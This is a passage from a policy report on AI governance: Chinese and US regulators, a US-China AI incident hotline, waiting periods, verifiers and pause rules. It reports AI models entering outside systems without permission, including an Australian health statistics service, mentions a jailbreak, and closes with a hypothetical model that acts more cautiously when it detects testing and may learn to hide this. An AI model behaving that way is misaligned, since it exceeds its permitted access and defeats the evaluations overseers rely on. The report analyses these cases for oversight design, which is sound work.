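The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the EU has no equivalent of the NSA. National governments can still give security officials a larger role. France, for example, put the secretariat that coordinates its defence and security policy in joint charge of its AI evaluation institute. This division gives the Commission independence from military customers, but it may also keep the Commission from learning what member states' intelligence services know.

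### China's civilian regulator and the party above it

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) must clear a generative AI service before a company can offer it to the Chinese public. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the CAC's filing system as the main checkpoint. Developers of large language models must pass a security assessment. The CAC draws on technical bodies for this assessment, including some with links to the police ministry. Much of the assessment concerns a model's output. A 2024 standard lists 31 risks, many of which involve political content, discrimination or privacy.

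The CAC is civilian but closely tied to the party's security apparatus. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the office of the party commission above it and is a deputy head of the party's propaganda department. Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, holds positions in that commission and in the party's national security commission. Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top leadership quickly through Cai.

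Several other Chinese bodies have a role. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security polices networks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology works on technical standards, while the National Development and Reform Commission has growing influence over data centres and investment. The armed forces have their own teams that look for useful commercial AI and report up the military chain of command.

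The CAC's rules for generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that uses a model only internally does not need clearance, and neither does a military unit. It is not publicly known whether the armed forces have their own tests for frontier models.

Asia Society concludes that China has no body with clear authority to judge frontier risks. Most of the people who understand the models work in laboratories and research institutes that lack the authority to stop a release. The United States has a similar problem, because CAISI has expertise but little power. China's official safety framework has covered loss of control since its first version in 2024. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building their own test of models, but the concerns Chen described, such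 as data leaks and false answers, are milder than loss of control.

China also began using export controls in October, though more narrowly than Washington did against Anthropic. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) explained a draft list that adds 23 AI technologies. It would ban the export of AI methods for generating malicious code and restrict the export of AI methods for finding software flaws. One stated aim is to keep AI under human control. Companies must register such exports even while the list is in draft.

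The ministry said that letting foreigners use a restricted model online would not count as exporting it, but installing the model abroad would. In June, the US Commerce Department did treat online use by Anthropic's foreign customers as an export. Developers would get a licence almost automatically to release a model's technology as open source, so the Chinese rules would do little to stop dangerous weights from spreading. The rules also would not slow research inside China.

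Beijing could probably stop a training run at short notice, using clearances, investment rules or pressure on executives. In November 2020 regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. It is less clear who would make such a decision about AI. Asia Society thinks the important question is who can explain frontier AI to Xi and shape his view of it. Officials responsible for growth, security and ideology would all offer advice, and the public record does not show whose would prevail.

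### A hotline for AI incidents

Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. In Washington in September, they also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's abbreviation for super intelligence. China's version uses "AI" instead. A separate agreement covered crisis communications between the two militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026).

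Incidents of this kind already cross borders. In June, during a training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is a US ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing might have had minutes to decide whether the United States had attacked. American and Chinese experts describe this danger in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

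Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American spokesman for the channel. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week before the leaders were due to meet again in Shenzhen on 19 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported the same gaps on 17 November.

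The Shenzhen meeting may have gone a little further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but didn't specify them, and the report is weak evidence on its own. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation the same day. He could accept a few bilateral guardrails and still reject a global treaty like the one Burnham wants.

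### Who should answer the phone?

The NSA would often be the American body best able to tell what a runaway AI agent was doing in a Chinese network, but it is also among those most likely to have broken into that network on purpose. Asia Society considers it an unlikely candidate for the early talks because it is a core intelligence organisation. Americans would similarly doubt a reassuring message from China's Ministry of State Security.

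Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's computers and think an accident and an attack equally likely. Then a message arrives that says it was an accident. If the sender always reports real accidents, the officials' confidence depends on how often they think it would send the same message to cover up an attack:

| Sender | Reports real accidents | Would lie about an attack | Chance of an accident, given the message | Chance of an accident, given silence |
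|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy agency | Always | Half the time | 67 per cent | 0 |
| Civilian body, fully informed | Always | One time in ten | 91 per cent | 0 |
| Civilian body, poorly informed | Half the time | One time in ten | 83 per cent | 36 per cent |

The civilian body is more believable in both cases. But if it learns of only half the accidents in time, it can't send a message about the other half, and silence makes an accident look more like an attack. A civilian office would therefore need to get information quickly from the security agencies and have permission to pass some of it to a rival.

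Another weakness of military lines is that governments tend to cut them when relations turn bad. China suspended several military talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The following February its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. But military contacts have also helped. According to Lawfare, American defence officials reportedly used a direct line in 2020 to reassure Chinese commanders who feared a surprise attack. logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes keeping the AI line for technical matters such as malfunctions, theft and loss of control, and sending hostile acts by either state through other channels. This division is sensible, although in the first hour nobody may know which kind of incident has occurred.

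An agreement to slow down AI development would require each government to check that the other was not secretly training a forbidden model. Satellites can find a large data centre, but governments might need intercepted messages or a human source to learn its purpose. Security agencies control all three sources of information. Nobody has yet verified a limit on AI training, so the agencies' advantage is an inference from older arms control.

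Using that advantage openly is harder, because an agency that accused China of cheating might have to reveal how it knew. Inspectors could check a site without exposing a spy, but an NSA inspector in a Shanghai data centre might learn how to break into it, and a Chinese intelligence officer at Anthropic might look for a way to steal the weights. Asia Society reports that even when Chinese researchers request access to models for what they say are safety tests, Washington can see the requests as attempts to obtain American technology.

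During the Cold War, the United States divided this work among several agencies. The State Department runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which grew out of a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union and exchanges messages around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the center as a model for the AI line. The Defense Department ran the inspections of missile sites under the treaty signed in 1987, and intelligence agencies watched from outside. Soviet officials accepted military inspectors because the treaty specified what the inspectors could see and gave Soviet inspectors similar rights in the United States.

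Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a comparable division for AI, with military and non-military groups under one coordinating body. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges between government technical experts, and discussing limits on releases only after some trust has returned. IFP wants the two governments to start preparing ways to verify limits now, with national AI institutes building the technical skills. Britain's institute could help with that. CAISI would be the natural American partner, but China would first have to choose a counterpart with the expertise to judge a model and the authority to act on the result.

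## Who else could hold the power to slow AI?

Congress could give the power to slow AI to a civilian regulator, a new agency for security reviews, or government-approved private verifiers. It could also leave the decision to the companies, or have security agencies assess the threat while a civilian body decides how to respond. So far only the companies' own voluntary arrangement exists. As of early December 2026, none of the bills that would change this had become law.

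### A regulator that could stop a training run

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside testers would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release.

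By November he wanted the government to have power over training as well. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarised the five principles in Amodei's outline for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks of every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models and can block a release or an internal training run.
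- Outside evaluators work inside the companies with the access employees have, like the examiners whom bank supervisors send to large banks.
- A company waits before it uses a new model to help build the next one.
- A "qualified agency" holds back models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

Parekh, a technology writer, thinks the power to block training and the capability levels together amount to "something close to a license to train". In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability levels because they let a company move faster by making its model safer, whereas a limit on computing power slows careful and careless companies equally.

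The outline doesn't specify which agency is "qualified". Congress could choose CAISI, a new commission or the NSA. Choosing the NSA would give a security agency the legal power over training that it now lacks. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Such a process would normally include written reasons and a right to go to court, although judges tend to defer to the government on questions of danger.

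OpenAI has been more specific about the agency. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's policy framework would make a strengthened CAISI the government's main body for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. The institute objects that OpenAI presents its requirements as a list, when some of them cannot work until others are in place. For example, before CAISI could use a power to stop training, it would need a legal right to inspect models inside companies, tests that can detect the danger, and far more staff than it has now.

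Aviation also shows the risk of relying on the industry's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety checking on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. At Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, bank examiners found many of the weaknesses before the bank collapsed in 2023, but did not make it fix them in time. Evaluators inside an AI company would need someone outside it who was willing to act on their reports.

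A civilian regulator might not be independent of the president either. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss some agency heads whom Congress had tried to protect. A president who wanted a model released could then replace an official who refused to allow it.

### How much would a waiting period slow AI?

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14 days, which it may extend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, links the shorter wait to investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month.

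A company can keep using its older models during the wait, so it loses less time than the rule suggests. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken the new model *w/s* days. If the successor takes longer than that to build, the delay is

w × (1 − 1/s)

| Wait | Delay if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
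|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 days | 9 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 20 days | 40 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 60 days | 81 days |

A wait therefore has little effect while each model is only somewhat better at research than the last, but a much larger effect if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Even if a new model could design its successor in an afternoon, a 90-day wait would limit AI to about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would limit it to 26.

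Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's 14-day wait applies after it trains a model that "advances the frontier". That leaves the company to judge which models qualify. Its six-week training delay will probably slow it more than the 14-day wait.

On 8 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a stricter rule in SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The waiting period would run from a company's last change to a model's weights. Until it ended, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research. The bill would also limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into such research.

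Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. They advised one of the groups sponsoring it, so they are not neutral. A limit on the percentage of computing power a company uses for research has a loophole, because the company could do more research if it built more data centres for its customers.

### A new agency for security reviews

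Rasser proposed his agency in July, after Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline. Congress would create it by statute to review the security risks of frontier models, and give it emergency powers written for that purpose. Rasser wants it to have proper funding and safeguards against capture, where a regulator starts to serve the industry it regulates or the politicians above it. He also wants the United States and its allies to eventually recognise one another's reviews, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat the same tests in every country.

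In June such an agency might have started by trying to reproduce Amazon's jailbreak. If it succeeded, it could have asked Anthropic to respond within a day and then ordered the smallest remedy that dealt with the danger, such as switching off one function. A good emergency law would also make each order expire after a few weeks unless the agency justified extending it.

Rasser expects critics to say that industry or politicians would capture the agency. He replies that this has already happened without such an agency, because in June officials acted on one company's unconfirmed claim about another. His reply is convincing for emergencies, when somebody in government will act whether or not the agency exists, but less so for slow decisions, because a company that deals with the same reviewers for years has more time to win them over.

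His proposal is about national security, so Congress would have to state whether a model that deceives its developer counts as a security risk. If the law covered only hacking, weapons and theft, the agency could lack the authority to use its emergency powers on such a model.

### Private verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

An independent verification organisation is a government-approved private body that checks whether an AI developer meets safety requirements. The idea is the core of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported that they had taken it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, called the FRONTIER Act the most complete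 federal framework for such checks so far.

The Obernolte-Franklin bill would require developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of these requirements would give anyone the power to stop a release or a training run. An auditor could report that a developer had broken its own safety plan, but someone else would have to make the developer stop.

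Leicht supports the bill because groups such as METR and Redwood Research have more expertise than anyone else outside the developers. He argues that if they grew faster than the government's own testing teams, officials would find it hard to claim that only the NSA could do the work. Verifiers could also help an agency with a small budget by doing the expensive testing while the agency made the decisions.

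If developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers would have a reason to be lenient. Accounting had this problem before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid huge debts. Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step, but argues that oversight will start too late unless verifiers are truly independent and developers keep records as events happen. A regulator could assign verifiers to companies and collect the fees itself, so that verifiers would not lose contracts for being strict.

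### An accident investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes what it thinks caused the accident and recommends changes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can accept or reject. The law also keeps the board's conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from helping its investigators.

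Leicht mentions the board as a model for AI and would be even happier if independent groups had similar powers. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face break-in because they were given access to the records, whereas an investigator with a subpoena would not have needed permission.

Such a body could slow AI only indirectly, by giving regulators and the public a reason to act. But it would have little reason to hide a failure, because it would neither have approved the model nor want to use it. A security agency that had cleared a model for release would have more reason to hide a failure, such as the model later breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

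### The White House accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

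Under this arrangement, each company uses its own evidence to decide when to slow down, and there is no ruling to appeal. David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who also signed the accord, called it only "a start", and its text allows for future laws.

Self-regulation has produced some restraint. Besides Anthropic's delays, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, Parekh reports. The companies know their own models best and can act without waiting for a hearing. But on the day they signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems.

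Board oversight can also fail when a lot of money is at stake. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors objected, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

Leicht writes that the White House also wants a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which could be much stronger than the accord. The one for American stockbrokers can fine its members or expel them from the business, and a government agency approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI version could enforce a common waiting period, but Congress would probably have to make membership compulsory, since the most reckless developer would have the most reason not to join.

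### Could an agreement to slow down be illegal?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, plaintiffs in a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of making an illegal deal. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down together, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and that much of the coordination took place on the day of the essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they filed in federal court in northern California. The case appears to be pending.

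Antitrust law punishes agreements between competitors, and the plaintiffs will have to show there was one. Several chief executives publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, but that alone isn't a promise to delay a product. Companies can also lawfully slow down at the same time if each decides for itself.

If the court found an agreement, a safety motive might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that engineers should not compete on price because cheap work could make buildings unsafe. The judges held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would therefore be taking a legal risk if they privately agreed on a 90-day wait, even a sensible one.

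AI companies have safer ways to slow development than a private agreement. They may jointly ask Congress for a law, and a company that obeys a waiting period set by statute does not need an agreement with its rivals. They could also try the antitrust defence in the Defense Production Act, though its national defence test would put the decision close to the security agencies again.

### Security agencies advise, civilians decide

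Leicht expects the government to take more control of AI whatever anyone says, and thinks the realistic aim is to divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside experts. He thinks people who fear AI and people who want it to spread quickly should both support this, because a security agency working alone might accept too much danger in order to use a model, or might keep a useful model from everyone else.

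The United States already divides power in this way when foreigners want to buy American companies. The Treasury chairs the committee that reviews these deals. The Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat but has no vote. The committee can impose conditions, but only the president can block a deal. A full review can take 105 days, including 15 for the president's decision.

A similar law for AI might work like this:

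1. The Director of National Intelligence estimates how far behind foreign rivals are and whether they could steal the model.
2. The NSA tests its hacking abilities, while CAISI and independent verifiers test it for deception and loss of control.
3. A civilian commission receives all the reports and has 30 days to allow the model, attach conditions or order a delay.
4. The developer sees the unclassified reasons and can appeal to a court, and the congressional committees see everything.

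The commission would still depend on intelligence it could not easily check. In 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, but the State Department's small intelligence bureau disagreed and was right. If the NSA reported that China was only weeks behind, commissioners would need their own cleared staff and a second opinion from another agency, because otherwise the NSA could in effect decide the case by how it described the threat.

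Leicht admits that such an arrangement would not stop a government determined to ignore it. It would only make secret control harder to establish.

### One project run by the government

Some people expect the US government to eventually merge the leading companies' work into a single project. This would make it much simpler to slow AI domestically, because one director could pause the most advanced training without worrying about American competitors. But the same director would be responsible for winning any race with China, and outsiders might not have models good enough to check the project's claims.

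Pause rules would help if Congress wrote them before the project began. For example, the law could require the project to stop training within a day if evaluators found that a model behaved differently when it was being tested, or if someone stole its weights. The rules should describe observable events, because a rule to stop "if the model is unsafe" would leave the director to decide what counted as unsafe.

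A board would then have to approve any restart. To bind the director, it would need more than a right to give advice:

- Its members would have fixed terms, security clearances and their own testers, and no job in the project.
- The computing centre would release chips for a new training run only after the board had voted.
- The board would report every pause and restart to Congress, in secret if necessary.

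Control over the chips matters most, because a director who ignored a vote would still need them to train a model. Even so, a president might dismiss the board or order the computing centre to ignore it. The safeguards would also not constrain a foreign project unless other governments accepted similar rules and allowed inspections.

### Do such rules favour large companies?

Sacks called the companies' appeal for a slowdown a bid for regulatory capture. There is a reasonable argument behind this, because regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. For example, a $5 million audit would take 0.05 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, but 10 per cent if it were $50 million. Large companies also have more lawyers and can send their experts to help write the tests.

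Recent bills are meant to address this by leaving small companies alone. The FRONTIER Act sets duties according to the developer's size, and Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it covers only a "handful of companies". SB 27's limits apply only to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 calculations.

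Slowing the leaders should also help companies that are behind. If Anthropic must wait 90 days before using its best model for research, a competitor has 90 days to catch up. Sacks's objection is stronger against licences or tests that every developer has to pass, and it also applies to a company just below a size threshold, which might avoid growing. A size threshold also creates a safety problem, since a small developer that cheaply copied a large model's abilities could have a dangerous model and few duties.

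### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has not reached a vote of the full House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that 11 AI bills, which seem to include the FRONTIER Act, had passed committee and that none had gone further. If the Act has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

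Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. The bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto. Amodei's five principles are an outline for a law, and Rasser's agency is a proposal in an essay.

In California, SB 27 and a companion bill, AB 1, had only just begun moving through the legislature at the start of the second week of December. SB 27's limits are meant to apply from 1 April 2027. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so meeting that date would probably require the two-thirds vote needed for urgent measures.

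Federal and state bills could also conflict. The FRONTIER Act might override SB 27, because its sponsors want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points and would let Congress override state law on frontier safety only very narrowly.

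### The options compared

Most of these bodies do not exist, so the table gives a judgement of how each would probably work.

| Who decides | Expertise | Independence from military goals | Speed | Openness | Enforceability | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian regulator | Low until it can hire | High | Weeks or months | High | High, with power over training | By companies or the president |
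| Security review agency | Good on hacking; uncertain on deception | Medium | Hours or days | Medium | High in emergencies | By companies or security agencies |
| Independent verifiers | High | High | Weeks | Medium | Low without a regulator | High if developers pay them |
| Accident investigator | Grows with each case | High | Months, after the event | High | Recommendations only | Low |
| Companies under the accord | Highest | Medium; several sell to the military | Fast if they are willing | Low | Almost none | They regulate themselves |
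| Shared authority | High if the agencies cooperate | Fairly high | Weeks, with temporary holds | Medium | High | Harder, because several bodies take part |
| Single government project | High | Low if defence officials run it | Immediate | Low | High inside the project | By its own leaders |

Several of these institutions can exist together. Verifiers and an accident investigator would give a regulator better information, and a security review agency could handle emergencies while a slower body decided on training.

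### A deceptive model and a six-month lead

Suppose a company has nearly finished training a model, and evaluators notice that it behaves more cautiously whenever its written reasoning mentions a test. They see this in 40 of 1,000 trials. The company wants three months to find the cause. American intelligence agencies estimate a rival country is six months behind, give or take two months.

A three-month delay would leave the United States one to five months ahead, while a six-month delay could leave it anywhere from two months ahead to two months behind. Whoever decides therefore needs to know how long the repair will take and how accurate the estimate of the lead is.

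Under Rasser's design, the security review agency could order a temporary stop that afternoon, if its legal remit covered deception. Its staff would repeat the tests, and its head would probably approve the three months. The harder decision comes at the end of that period, when the company reports that the suspicious behaviour now appears in only 2 of 1,000 trials. The repair may have worked, or the model may have learned not to mention the test in its written reasoning. By then the lead may be down to three months, and the agency's head would be tempted to accept the improved result because he or she would expect the blame if the rival caught up.

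With shared authority, the first stop might come a few days later unless CAISI could order it alone. After the three months, the verifiers would tell the commission that they could not distinguish a real repair from better concealment. The Director of National Intelligence would separately report on the lead. The commissioners could then allow training to finish but bar the company from using the model for research until better tests existed. They would also have to explain their choice to people who had read both reports.

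The commissioners might still disagree and fail to reach a majority. If the law ended a delay unless the commission renewed it, the company could resume training with the question unanswered. If the delay continued until a majority voted to end it, half the commissioners could hold the model back while the rival caught up. Congress would have to choose between these rules when it wrote the law, before anyone knew which country was ahead.
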